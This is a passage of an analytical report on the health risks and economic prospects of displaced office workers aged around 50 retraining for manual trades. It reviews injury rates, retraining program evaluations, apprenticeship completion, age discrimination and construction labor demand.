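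Death rates differ more sharply between jobs. In 2024, 0.4 registered nurses died of work injuries per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 5.3 electricians, 6.9 plumbers, 7.5 carpenters and 48.7 roofers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. The rate for office and administrative workers was 0.6 in 2022, according to the Bureau's *Number and rate of fatal work injuries, civilian workers*. At these rates, about one in 1,300 electricians would die at work over 15 years, compared with one in 140 roofers and one in 11,000 office workers. Choosing roofing over electrical work therefore adds far more risk of death than choosing electrical work over an office job.

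### Heavy work after 50

In *A longitudinal study of work-related injuries*, Baidwan, Gerberich and colleagues (2018) used the Health and Retirement Study to follow 7,212 Americans aged 50 or over who were working in 2004. They took each person's job demands from one interview and their injuries from a later one. The study counted only injuries that needed medical attention or interfered with work.

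People whose jobs needed physical effort all or almost all of the time had 2.2 times as many injuries as people whose jobs needed almost none. The ratio was 2.3 for heavy lifting and 2.2 for stooping, kneeling or crouching. People who did these things only some of the time had 46% to 74% more injuries than people who hardly did them.

These ratios adjust for age, sex, health and other factors. Before the adjustment, the most demanding jobs had nearly four times as many injuries. The adjusted figure may be too low for someone leaving an office, because it also accounts for whether a job was white-collar, blue-collar or service work, and a career changer moves between these categories.

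Injuries are fairly uncommon even in physically demanding jobs. Among people over 50 interviewed in 2004, 2.8% of those in jobs with almost no physical effort reported an injury since their previous interview, usually about two years earlier, compared with 7.9% of those in jobs with constant effort. But someone moving into heavy work would need to avoid injury for seven or eight two-year periods in a row to reach retirement unhurt.

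Injured people were also 78% more likely than uninjured people to later develop difficulty with everyday activities such as bathing and dressing, and 32% more likely to develop trouble walking or climbing stairs. These figures compare injured with uninjured people, so they don't show that heavy jobs cause such problems in people who avoid injury. Participants reported their own injuries and limitations, and failing health could have contributed to both.

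Injury frequency and severity follow different patterns by age. Workers aged 20 to 24 have the highest rate of injuries and illnesses that lead to days off, and those aged 35 to 44 have the lowest, according to the National Safety Council's *Work Injuries and Illnesses by Age*. Lean Blog's *Workplace Deaths by Age* (2026) gives the 2024 death rates as 2.5 per 100,000 workers aged 25 to 34, 4.1 for those aged 55 to 64 and 9.1 for those aged 65 or over. It warns that people of different ages do different jobs, so the rates don't prove that age itself causes the difference. In the Travelers claims, injured workers aged 60 or over missed 97 days on average, compared with 80 for all injured workers.

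### New to the job and over 45

People new to a job have more accidents at any age. Researchers at the Institute for Work & Health in Canada compared ten years of compensation claims in Ontario with the number of people at work (*Study finds persistence of higher injury risk for new workers*, 2012). Workers in their first month had over three times the risk of an injury that made them miss work that workers with more than a year in the job had. Among first-month workers, those over 45 had the highest risk.

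The Institute for Work & Health's *Review confirms prevention system's message about injury risks and new workers* (2019) reports that four of six sound studies found more acute injuries in the first year on the job, while six studies of muscle and joint problems gave no clear answer. Curtis Breslin, who led the review, says it is still unclear why newcomers get hurt. They may not know the work or the site, which better training would help with, or they may be given the more dangerous tasks, which it would not.

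The closest evidence on people who change industries late comes from Italy. Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013), in *Job tenure and work injuries*, linked the employment records of 58,271 male manual workers and apprentices to their compensated injuries. The injury rate in the first six months of a job was higher than after two years, by 22% among men over 40 and by 41% among men under 30. Younger newcomers also had more injuries in absolute terms, the opposite of what the Ontario researchers found. Ontario's claims cover office and shop workers as well as manual ones, so a different mix of jobs at each age may explain the contrast.

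Experience in the industry also mattered. During their first six months in a job, men over 40 who had worked before, but for less than a year in the same industry, had 10.9 injuries per 100 years worked, compared with 7.2 for men with more than five years in the industry. A claims adjuster who joined a building firm would be in the first group.

But the lowest rate, 3.7, was among men over 40 with no earlier record in the archive. That group could include former civil servants, because the archive leaves out public employment. The group was small and probably also included recent immigrants, so its low rate is weak evidence that former office workers face a low risk.

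Over a whole second career, being new adds surprisingly little risk. If an Ontario worker faces triple the usual risk for one month and the usual risk afterwards, the first month adds two extra months' worth of an experienced worker's risk. The Italian results for men over 40 show 22% more risk for six months, 13% more for the next six and 6% more in the second year:

0.22 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.235 years

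The extra risk of being new to the work adds just under three months' worth of injuries. Over 15 years, that raises the total by about 2%, whereas moving from finance to construction multiplies the injury rate by nearly seven. The extra risk comes at a bad time, since a first-year apprentice has given up an office salary and recouped almost none of the lost income. It also partly returns with each change of employer, and the Italian men averaged two contracts each in six years.

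### Wear over a working life

In *Work Characteristics Associated with Physical Functioning in Women*, Palumbo, De Roos and colleagues (2017) looked for gradual damage among 79,147 American women aged 50 to 79 in the Women's Health Initiative, a health study. Each woman listed up to three jobs she had held longest since age 18, and the researchers scored how physically demanding those jobs were using federal descriptions of occupations. They then looked at which women scored in the lowest quarter on a questionnaire about running, climbing stairs, bending and similar activities.

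Women whose jobs scored high on physical demand were 9% more likely to be in that lowest quarter, after adjustment for education and other factors. If the two halves of the sample were equal in size, about 26 in every 100 women from the more demanding jobs would have physical limitations, compared with 24 in every 100 of the others. When the researchers also adjusted for factors that might link the work to the limitations, such as body weight and smoking, the 9% figure fell to 4%.

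The effect is small partly because the study measured heavy work poorly. Its "physical demand" score mostly reflects the speed and coordination needed to run machinery. The study split the women at the median job, and most of them had done office, teaching or similar work, so a woman could be in the high-demand half without ever lifting anything heavy. The study also matched most job titles only to broad occupational groups, which would tend to hide real differences. So the result can't show that 15 years of plumbing would do little harm.

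The link holds up well in other respects. It was slightly stronger when the analysis included only women who were still working, so the healthy-worker effect probably didn't create it. It was also stronger for severe limitations than for mild ones.

Quinn, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *The physical activity health paradox* that a review for the World Health Organization linked high physical activity at work to more osteoarthritis and worse sleep in both sexes. The review also linked it to lower rates of several cancers, stroke and type 2 diabetes. Most of this evidence was of low or very low certainty.

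### The physical activity paradox

Exercise in free time is consistently associated with a longer life, but physical work often isn't. Researchers call this difference the physical activity paradox. They usually express it as a hazard ratio, which compares the risk of dying at any given time in two groups. A ratio of 0.70 means a 30% lower risk.

Lin and Zhao (2026), in *The physical activity paradox and all-cause mortality*, combined 12 earlier reviews and found a mortality ratio of about 0.70 for leisure activity and 1.12 for activity at work. Quinn and colleagues describe a 2018 meta-analysis of 17 studies in which men with highly active jobs had an 18% higher risk of death than men with less active jobs. Women with active jobs had a 10% lower risk, though that difference could be due to chance.

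One explanation is that leisure and work activity strain the heart differently. A jogger exercises hard for half an hour and then recovers. A laborer may work for eight hours with a raised heart rate and blood pressure, at an intensity too low to improve fitness and with too little rest. Low fitness makes this strain worse, which would be a particular problem for a newcomer of 50.

If heavy work raised the risk of death by 12%, it would cause more deaths than accidents do in most manual jobs. A US man of 60 has roughly a 1.2% chance of dying within a year. A 12% increase in that risk would mean about 144 extra deaths a year per 100,000 men of that age, which is 27 times the rate at which electricians die of work injuries and three times the rate for roofers.

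Critics doubt that the work is to blame. People in heavy jobs tend to have lower incomes, smoke more and have fewer choices about where they work. Smoking alone could produce a gap of this size. If smoking doubles the risk of death, and 30% of manual workers smoke compared with 15% of office workers, the risk among manual workers would be (0.70 + 0.30 × 2) / (0.85 + 0.15 × 2) = 1.13 times the risk among office workers, even if the work did no harm. Studies usually adjust for smoking, so it would bias their results only if the adjustment were incomplete. *Changes in leisure time physical activity, obesity-related morbidities* cites research in which moderate to high activity at work was associated with longer life after adjustment for socioeconomic status.

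The 1.12 figure also rests on narrow evidence, since the two reviews behind it share about 89% of their studies, and Lin and Zhao rate its certainty as low. In large Chinese cohorts totalling around 900,000 people, active jobs were instead associated with lower mortality. Results can also depend on how activity is measured. In a Swedish study of 807 people, those who reported more activity at work seemed to have more heart attacks and strokes, but the difference was within the range of chance. When the same people wore motion sensors, those who were more active at work had 57% fewer heart attacks and strokes.

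Selection can make heavy work look more harmful than it is, because poorer people end up in heavy jobs, or safer than it is, because of the healthy-worker effect. The critics' explanation is fairly persuasive for a gap as small as 12%. If they are right, a former accountant who doesn't smoke would keep most of their health advantage in a trade. If the strain explanation is right, the accountant would face the harm, but for 15 years instead of a working lifetime.

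### Leaving early

Nobody has measured how often people who enter a trade at 50 have to give it up for health reasons, but the rate matters a great deal for whether the training pays. Suppose a fixed share q of them leave every year. The expected number of working years after a four-year apprenticeship, out of a possible 11, is:

expected years = (1 − q)⁵ + (1 − q)⁶ + … + (1 − q)¹⁵

If 2% of entrants leave each year, the average entrant stays for 9.0 years. If 5% leave, the average falls to 6.7 years, barely long enough to recover the cost of training that takes six years to pay back.

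Research suggests that getting hurt often leads to losing a job. Baidwan and colleagues cite a study in which nursing home workers who had been hurt had about twice the odds of later losing their jobs against their will. In another study, about 40% of Maryland workers who had claimed compensation for repetitive strain in the hand or arm reported losing a job within the next few years. A study of unionized men found no such link, so union membership may offer some protection.

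In one study, injured people were 19% more likely to cut their hours or retire, but the result is not entirely clear because the gap appeared only after adjustment for age, health and other differences.

Strain may also keep people off work without any accident. In a Danish study of 929 manual workers described by Quinn and colleagues, replacing 20 minutes of lighter activity at work with moderate or vigorous activity was associated with a 15% higher risk of long-term sickness absence, while the same change in leisure time was associated with a 20% lower risk.

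Under US disability rules, someone who leaves a trade injured at 57, after seven years in it, would be assessed differently from an office worker with the same injury, because the old desk job would fall outside the five-year period that examiners consider.

### Who might be healthier for it

Office work also has health risks. In a Taiwanese study of 481,688 workers, people who mostly sat at work had a 16% higher risk of death than those who mostly didn't, and a 34% higher risk of dying from heart and circulatory disease. People who alternated between sitting and moving did as well as those who mostly moved. Someone who leaves a desk for a job that mixes driving, diagnosing faults and moderate physical work might therefore benefit, especially if they still exercise in their free time. Many manual workers exercise less because they are tired, which would remove some of the benefit.

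In an Ontario study of 7,320 workers, those whose jobs mainly involved standing had about twice the risk of heart disease of those who mainly sat. The margin of error ran from no difference to four times the risk.

Some people might like the work better, though none of these studies measured whether career changers did. Palumbo and colleagues found that women whose jobs called for problem solving and critical thinking were 6% less likely to have physical limitations later. An electrician tracing a fault does that kind of work, but someone whose office job has been reduced to approving an AI system's output may not.

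Workplaces are also becoming safer in some ways. US private employers reported 15% fewer injuries in 2025 than in 2016. Better lifting equipment and shorter shifts could protect older newcomers in particular. Deaths in construction have been harder to reduce. The 2024 rate of 9.2 per 100,000 workers was the lowest since 2011, but Construction Dive reports that the rate has stayed between nine and ten for more than a decade. Falls, slips and trips still cause about 38% of the deaths.

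## What past retraining programs achieved

Displaced workers give up months or years of pay to train for a new job. The US government has run large training programs since the 1960s. Economists' estimates of how much training raises earnings range from nothing to more than a third, and much of the difference comes from whom they compared the trainees with.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

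Pursuit, a New York program that trains people for technology jobs, reported that its fellows' pay rose from about $18,000 a year to about $85,000. J-PAL North America (2022), a research center, planned a randomized trial with Pursuit because those figures can't show how much of the rise the program caused. People who apply to a demanding course and get in tend to be more determined than those who don't, and some would have found better jobs anyway.

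Earnings also tend to rebound without training. People usually look for training just after losing a job or having their hours cut, so their income when they enroll is unusually low. Economists call this the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. Suppose a claims adjuster earns $60,000 a year until a layoff, $20,000 in the year of enrollment and $48,000 two years later. Income has risen by $28,000 since enrollment, but if similar adjusters who never trained now earn $46,000, the course added only $2,000. The adjuster also still earns $12,000 less than before the layoff.

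In a randomized trial, a lottery decides who is offered training, so the people who get an offer differ from those who don't only by chance. Other studies compare trainees with untrained people of the same age, schooling and past pay, or look for cases where an administrative accident assigned training effectively at random. Matching can't account for differences in determination, because government records don't measure it.

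### The national trial of public training

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), which now funds most federal job-search help and retraining, replaced the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA). The Labor Department commissioned a randomized trial of the two main WIA programs, one open to adults in general and one for "dislocated" workers, mostly people who had lost jobs through layoffs or closures. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the results after 30 months. More than 34,000 people at over 200 job centers took part between November 2011 and April 2013. Mathematica and its partners chose the 28 local areas at random, so the findings apply nationally.

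The lottery put each person in one of three groups. The full-service group could get every service, including money for training. The counseling group could get personal help from staff but no WIA money for training, and the basic group could use only services open to anyone, such as job listings.

Half of the full-service group enrolled in training, but so did 41% of the counseling group, who paid for it themselves or found other funds. The offer of WIA money therefore raised enrollment by only nine percentage points. The two groups' earnings did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence against training. If training had raised each trainee's earnings by $3,000 a year, the full-service group's average would have risen by only 0.09 × $3,000, or $270, which the trial could not have detected. Mathematica calls the evidence on training inconclusive, though more suggestive of no gain,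 and the earnings people gave up while studying made the training a net cost over the period.

The counseling group earned 20% more than the basic group according to surveys and 7% more according to government records. Both gains are surprisingly large, given that the counseling group received on average only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help. This may be partly because counselors steered people toward better courses, since the counseling group was more likely to earn a credential. An hour with a good counselor costs little, and a displaced office worker would probably benefit from one before choosing any course.

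Completing a course often did not lead to the intended job. Only 41% of people in the full-service group who trained for a particular occupation found work in it, and about one in five trainees left a program before finishing.

The trial is a poor guide to how an accountant would fare as an apprentice. About 77% of the participants had no more than a high-school education, and about a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. The typical course lasted about five months, and unemployment averaged around 8% in the year most of them joined. An accountant would bring more schooling and a steadier work history, but would have to give up an office salary for years instead of months.

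### Programs that choose their trainees

Sector programs train people for one industry with strong local demand, such as health care, and work closely with its employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomized evaluations of eight programs, with 6,465 participants. Earnings rose by 14% to almost 40% in the year after training, and by 12% to 34% at the latest follow-up in the evaluations that continued for at least five years. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment.

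The table gives each program's effect on earnings, with years counted from the lottery. The seven-year results come from Kanengiser and Schaberg (2022), *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years*.

| Program | Trained people for | Year 2 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up | Computing, business and finance | 39% | 34% (year 5) |
| Per Scholas | Computing | 35% and 26% (two trials) | 14% (year 7) |
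| Project Quest | Health care, including nursing | Slight loss | 15% (year 11) |
| JVS Boston | Clerical and medical office work | 27–35% | – |
| Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership | Construction, manufacturing and health care | 27–35% | – |
| Madison Strategies | Transportation and manufacturing | 12–26% | Not significant (year 7) |
| Towards Employment | Health care and manufacturing | 12–26% | Not significant (year 7) |
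| St. Nicks Alliance | Environmental cleanup | Little or none | Not significant (year 7) |

The largest lasting gains came from training for computing, business and finance, the fields now most exposed to language models. These programs mostly moved low-paid workers into office jobs. The evidence on training for manual work is more mixed. The Wisconsin program, which employers and unions designed together, did very well with courses of two to eight weeks, but its evaluation covered only two years. Madison Strategies' early gain was no longer statistically significant by year 7. However, the field of work may not explain the gap between sites, because Per Scholas had run sector programs for years, while Madison Strategies and Towards Employment were new to the approach.

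Project Quest has the longest record of any program that trained people for hands-on jobs. Its participants, mostly Hispanic women, studied full-time at community colleges for one to three years and earned slightly less than the control group during the first two years. Their earnings were reliably higher from year 4 and averaged 17% more over years 3 to 11. On that pattern, someone who started at 50 would be about 54 before the gain was clear. Kanengiser and Schaberg note, however, that a federal program of health care training for low-income people showed no effect on earnings after three years, and neither did several other programs similar to Year Up.

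Both the successful and the unsuccessful programs selected their participants. WorkAdvance, the trial that covered Per Scholas, St. Nicks Alliance, Madison Strategies and Towards Employment, required reading and math at a sixth- to tenth-grade level or a high-school diploma, depending on the site. Applicants also had to meet requirements such as passing a drug test and attending interviews, which tended to weed out the less motivated. The lottery came after this screening, so the trials measured the effect of training only on people who passed. J-PAL North America lists as an open question whether looser screening would produce similar gains.

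Displaced knowledge workers would pass the academic tests easily, but many would not meet the other entry conditions. WorkAdvance accepted adults who were unemployed or earning less than $15 an hour and whose family income was below twice the federal poverty level. A laid-off lawyer with a working spouse would usually have been ineligible. Year Up took only people aged 18 to 24, and the average age at the WorkAdvance sites was between 31 and 35. The Labor Department's evidence reviewers, CLEAR (2026), give the seven-year WorkAdvance study their top rating for causal evidence, but that rating covers only how well the trial measured effects on its own participants.

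Trials like these also don't measure harm to people outside them. If a graduate of a course takes a job that an untrained applicant would otherwise have got, the trial shows a gain although total employment is unchanged. Katz and colleagues cite an experiment with job-search help for young people in France, which found that such displacement was substantial where unemployment was high but not where it was low. They expect less of it from sector programs, which aim at growing industries. Displacement could be greater if a wave of AI layoffs came during a recession.

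### Workers laid off by imports and closures

Displaced workers with long careers behind them are closer to the people who are advised to learn a trade. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a program for Americans who lost jobs to foreign competition, offered long training courses and extended unemployment benefits while they studied. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

Two evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached nearly opposite conclusions. The official one, which the Labor Department published in 2012, matched participants with similar unemployed people and found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) relied on differences between the government investigators who decided whether each layoff qualified. Petitions were assigned to investigators almost at random, and some investigators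 approved far more than others. Workers whose layoffs qualified because of a lenient investigator gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but over ten years they earned roughly $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions were denied.

Hyman's comparison is more convincing because it relies on chance assignment, which is unrelated to a worker's prospects. People who find a job quickly after a layoff have little reason to enter a long course, so the trainees in the official evaluation may have had worse prospects from the start. Four years is also a short time to judge training that can take two years. But Hyman's estimate covers the combined effect of the whole program, including income support, and applies best to workers with borderline cases.

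The annual earnings gain from retraining in Hyman's study shrank to nothing by the tenth year. Retraining that costs $60,000 would pay for itself in six years if it raised earnings by a steady $10,000 a year. If that gain instead shrank by $1,000 each year, it would total $55,000 and never cover the cost.

In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan linked community college transcripts to earnings records for workers displaced in Washington State in the early 1990s. They found that a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. A year of technical vocational, math or science courses raised earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women, while less technical courses added little or nothing. About a third of the gain from technical courses came from higher hourly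 pay, and the rest from working more hours.

In a companion study of displaced workers aged 35 or over, the same economists found that a year of college raised older workers' earnings by about as much as younger workers', though older workers were less likely to enroll. This is some evidence that middle-aged people can learn a new occupation, but it is weaker for people of 50, since many of the older workers were much younger than that.

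Students chose their own courses, so technical courses may have attracted people who would have earned more anyway. The economists compared each person's earnings with their earlier earnings. This accounts for lasting differences in ability, but not for changes in circumstances, such as a job offer that depended on taking a particular course.

### What the recent federal records show

Two studies have used WIOA records to test whether retraining protects people from automation. One of them, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), uses data on 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024 to compare trainees with similar people who got only job-search help. Before 2020, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,000 a quarter more than their matches. By 2022–2024 the gap was $3,000. The paper attributes the gains mainly to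 moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

An extra $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, or 30% of the roughly $40,000 the average trainee had earned before. That is a large return on a program that many economists had written off, but it may be overstated. Caseworkers help decide who trains, and may favor people with better prospects. Occupation records exist for only 22% of training periods, and the matched sample in an August 2025 draft came to 108,215. In that draft, Hyman and colleagues put more weight on the tight labor market of the time, when employers short of staff were willing to hire newly trained people. If the tight labor market explains the gains, returns would fall in the mass layoffs that people fear from AI.

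Trainees who aimed for highly exposed occupations still gained, but 29% less than exposed workers who took more general training, which supports the view that workers benefit from leaving exposed work. But the trainees were mostly lower-income workers, and their most common exposed jobs had included customer service, office clerical work and cashiering. Karen Ni, one of the economists, warns in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* against concluding from these results that everyone should enroll in a training program.

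Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are much gloomier. They analyzed 23 million WIOA records and scored each person's change of circumstances as:

score = 0.5 × wage change + 0.25 × fall in routine mental work + 0.25 × fall in routine physical work

Each part of the score runs from −1 to 1, and a total above zero counts as success. For example, a person whose wage part is 0.2, whose routine mental work falls by 0.2 and whose routine physical work rises by 0.4 scores 0.1 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.05, a small success. Among people with usable job records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. About 58% of people without training succeeded by this measure, compared with 61% of those with it. Most successes came from higher pay, with little change in how routine the work was.

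Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the rise in pay was recovery from the Ashenfelter dip, the temporary fall in earnings that often precedes training. Trainees had typically earned about half as much beforehand as other participants, so they had more room to recover. This is discouraging for displaced professionals, who start from high salaries. Success was less common among people with more education, and less common in New York (46%) than in Alabama (67%).

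The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they describe different people. Fewer than 5% of the records that Jacobs and Canedy used involve formal training, so their averages mostly describe people who got help with a résumé or a job search. Hyman and colleagues studied only people who trained. Jacobs and Canedy's success rate fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, while Hyman and colleagues found that the returns to training rose in the same years. Both findings can be true if people who received only job-search help fared worse while trainees' outcomes held steady, because the return to training is the difference between the two groups' outcomes.

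The studies also judge the same move differently. Hyman and colleagues count a move from office clerk to packer as an escape from AI, because clerks are among the workers most exposed to it and packers among the least. The same move could lower the score that Jacobs and Canedy give, because packing is repetitive physical work. They chose routine work as their measure because computers and conventional machines, rather than AI, were the main threat between 2017 and 2023. Which measure suits a clerk today depends on how soon robots can pack boxes.

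Both studies need earnings after the program to calculate a result, so they leave out many of the worst outcomes and are not a reliable guide to people who never found work. Jacobs and Canedy's detailed occupational results use about 1% of the records, probably from places with better-run programs. These figures are therefore likely to be too optimistic, yet they show only modest success.

They find a steady decline with age:

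| Age | Share with a successful outcome |
|---|---|
| 20–24 | 65% |
| 30–34 | 59% |
| 40–44 | 56% |
| 50–54 | 53% |
| 60–64 | 47% |

This age penalty shows that changing jobs gets harder with age. It is not evidence that training works less well for older people, because most people in the table did not train and older participants were more likely to be unemployed when they joined. The Washington State study compared people who trained with people who didn't and found that college helped both age groups about equally. A displaced worker of 50 can therefore expect a worse outcome than a 25-year-old but still gain about as much from a good course.

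### Moves into and out of manual work

The most impressive retraining results for people who had to change the kind of work they did come from Denmark, where the workers were leaving manual jobs. In *Changing Tracks* (2023), Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Pernille Plato studied workers who had been physically injured in accidents at work. Only some had the vocational training needed to enter a bachelor's program, and the economists used that difference to estimate the effect of the degree. Higher education moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs, and those who retrained earned about 25% more than before they were hurt. The economists estimate that the subsidies paid for themselves four times over, and that too few middle-aged workers retrained.

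Moving from knowledge work to manual work may not go as well. The degrees built on what people already knew, so an injured carpenter could use years of building experience in a job planning construction. They also led to work that people could still do despite their injuries. An accountant who becomes a carpenter uses little of their accounting knowledge and relies on physical capacity that may already be declining. Building on experience still helps, though. A medical secretary who trains as a medical assistant already knows the clinic's vocabulary, records and routines, which a former programmer would have to learn.

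WIOA's records contain the closest thing to direct evidence on moves from office to manual work. Among people who received formal training, the most common earlier occupation was customer service representative, at 4.2%, followed by cashier and freight laborer. Jacobs and Canedy found that after training, 16.1% were driving heavy trucks, 5.2% were registered nurses, 4.8% were licensed practical nurses and 3.1% were medical assistants. The share in customer service had fallen to 3.2%. Some people clearly do leave desk jobs for physical work with public help, but the figures list occupations before and after training separately, so they don't show how many of the new truck drivers had worked in an office.

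Most of these destinations were care and driving jobs, and no building trade was among the leading ones. One reason is probably that training vouchers are small. Jacobs and Canedy cite about 200,000 vouchers a year at a total cost of $500 million, or about $2,500 each. That can pay for a short truck-driving course, but it would cover only a small part of a household's expenses during years of training. They also cite an estimate that around 40% of participants enter low-wage support jobs, such as nursing assistant, with little chance of promotion.

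The evidence on office workers moving into manual jobs is indirect. It suggests that short courses can lead them to driving and care work, and longer ones to better-paid nursing jobs. For a former lawyer or programmer who wants to become an electrician, the closest evidence comes from apprenticeships, but most apprentices came from other backgrounds.

### Getting through an apprenticeship

Registered apprenticeships, which meet government standards, and customized training, which employers help design, both had a 71% success rate in the WIOA records, among the highest. Jacobs and Canedy emphasize these results because earlier research also favors programs that involve employers. Job readiness training, which is much less intensive, had a slightly higher rate of 73%, but that figure is based on fewer than 60 people.

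The apprenticeship result is based on about 1,900 people and is more modest than it looks. Apprentices succeeded more often than people without training, but both groups had the same average wage score, 0.10. The records cover only the first four quarters after a program ends, so they miss later raises. Employers also choose their apprentices, presumably picking people they expect to do well. Jacobs and Canedy found a positive effect after matching apprentices with similar participants, but they caution that matching can't capture everything an employer notices in an interview.

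An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, each with about 2,000 hours of paid work plus classroom instruction. A roofer's takes up to three years. The Labor Department has put the completion rate for registered apprenticeships at below 35%. If 35 out of 100 people finish a four-year program, an average of about 23% of those remaining drop out each year, since 0.77⁴ is about 0.35.

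At that rate, the illustrative chance of a successful move falls from about one in three to about one in seven. The first figure assumed five conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met. The second lowers the chance of getting through training to 35% and keeps the other four at 80% (0.8⁴ × 0.35). It is probably too pessimistic, because leaving an apprenticeship is not always a failure. Some people leave for a better-paid job in the same trade, and some lose their place because a contractor runs out of work. In trades that require a license, however, leaving early can mean never being allowed to work alone.

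People who start at 50 could be more or less likely than average to finish. A former project manager who has chosen to give up a career may be more committed than a 19-year-old trying out a trade, and will probably find the classroom part easier. But in the WIA trial, people left courses because of illness and money trouble as well as because they found jobs, and the first two are likely to affect someone with a mortgage and an aging back more. Older entrants would also have to attend evening classes while coping with the extra muscle strain that Norwegian researchers found in older construction workers. If better motivation cut the yearly dropout rate from 23% to 15%, 52% would finish a four-year program, but only 44% would finish a five-year one. Older entrants could therefore benefit from asking about credit for earlier schooling or experience, which some programs use to shorten the training.

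Until 1996, US age-discrimination rules let apprenticeship programs turn people away for being too old. The law that protects workers aged 40 or over from hiring discrimination now generally covers apprenticeships too, but a 50-year-old beginner still has to persuade an employer or a union committee to take them on.

### Getting hired at 50

Researchers measure age discrimination by sending employers invented résumés that differ mainly in the applicant's age, then counting the replies. David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button sent more than 40,000 applications for *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2019). The invented applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and applied for jobs as administrative assistants, retail salespeople, janitors and security guards.

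Age hurt women applying for administrative jobs the most. Employers called back 14.4% of those around 30, 10.3% of those around 50 and 7.6% of those around 65. The evidence of discrimination against older men was much weaker, including in janitorial and security work. So a displaced secretary in her sixties may meet the most resistance in the occupation she knows best, which would weaken the argument that displaced workers should stay close to their old jobs.

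A Swedish experiment found a stronger effect of age than the one found for janitors, and across a wider range of jobs. Magnus Carlsson and Stefan Eriksson sent over 6,000 invented applications from applicants aged 35 to 70 for jobs that included truck driving, cleaning and cooking. Callbacks began to fall substantially in applicants' early forties and were very rare close to retirement age, with a steeper fall for women. Employers' doubts about older people's ability to learn new tasks seemed to explain part of the pattern. Those doubts would be especially damaging to career changers, whose applications depend on being able to learn.

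These experiments probably understate the difficulty for a former office worker, because their older applicants generally had suitable experience, which a 50-year-old applying for a first plumbing job lacks. On the other hand, real applicants, unlike the invented ones in these experiments, can ask a friend in the trade for an introduction or take a short course whose instructors know local contractors. Sector programs put a lot of effort into such introductions, and Katz and colleagues think this is one reason the programs help people whom employers would otherwise overlook.

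Even a successful applicant may have to accept a large pay cut, and some evidence suggests that replacing part of the lost pay helps. TAA offered wage insurance to people aged 50 or over who took lower-paid jobs. It covered up to half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years, with a total cap of $10,000 under its most recent rules. Jacobs and Canedy cite research finding that the insurance got people back to work sooner and raised their long-term earnings. For an accountant who went from $80,000 to $45,000 as a trainee technician, half the difference would be $17,500 a year, so the payments would reach the cap after about seven months.

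## How many workers the trades can train and employ

Moving into a trade can work for one person but fail as a plan for millions, because applicants compete for the same instructors and first-year places. An accountant who decides to become an electrician needs one apprenticeship and one employer, but if 100,000 accountants decide to do so in the same year, each one's chances fall.

### Openings in the trades and in care

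The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects each occupation's average annual openings over the coming decade. An opening is a job for someone new to the occupation, either because employment is growing or because someone has left the occupation for good. The table compares these openings with 371,000 people, 1% of the 37.1 million Americans in the jobs most exposed to language models. The last column shows how long each occupation would take to absorb the 371,000 people if it hired nobody else.

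| Occupation | Openings a year | Median pay, May 2025 | Time to absorb 371,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 72,700 | $63,190 | 5.1 years |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 44,000* | $63,800 | 8.4 years |
| Construction laborers and helpers | 137,000 | $46,680 | 2.7 years |
| All construction and extraction jobs | 587,000 | $59,540 | 8 months |
| Home health and personal care aides | 765,800* | $35,800 | 6 months |

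The starred figures are from the 2024–34 projections and the others are from 2025–35. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects 1.9 million openings a year across health care, but that total includes doctors, pharmacists and others who need years of study.

Most openings come from turnover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow by 75,900 over ten years, or about 7,600 a year. The other nine out of ten openings arise because electricians retire or change occupation. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the country will add 847,300 home health and personal care aides by 2035, or about 85,000 a year. That is only a ninth of the yearly openings for aides, and the rest exist because aides leave. A displaced clerk could find a job as an aide quickly, but would face the same low pay that drives others out.

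School-leavers, immigrants and workers from other trades already fill most openings in the trades each year, so an opening isn't necessarily hard to fill. Office workers would have to compete with these applicants or take jobs that nobody else fills. Industry groups try to count these unfilled jobs when they announce a shortage.

### What the shortage figures measure

Associated Builders and Contractors (2026), a trade association, estimates that US construction must attract 349,000 net new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. One in every 106 exposed workers would be enough to meet the estimated need for 2026.

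The association bases its estimate on a forecast of construction spending, not a count of vacancies. It assumes that every extra $1 billion creates about 3,450 jobs, a rate it derives from past spending and employment. Its members are contractors, who benefit when more people compete for construction jobs. *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* includes both the estimate and a request for a new worker visa system.

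The estimates also change a lot. According to Construction Dive's *Construction's new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*, the association put the need at 439,000 for 2025 and at more than half a million in each of the two years before. Construction Owners' *Construction Worker Shortage Looms Into 2026* (January 1, 2026) gave about 499,000 for 2026, but two weeks later the association's figure was 350,000, or 30% lower. Demand could be very different by the time someone who began a four-year apprenticeship because of one year's estimate qualifies.

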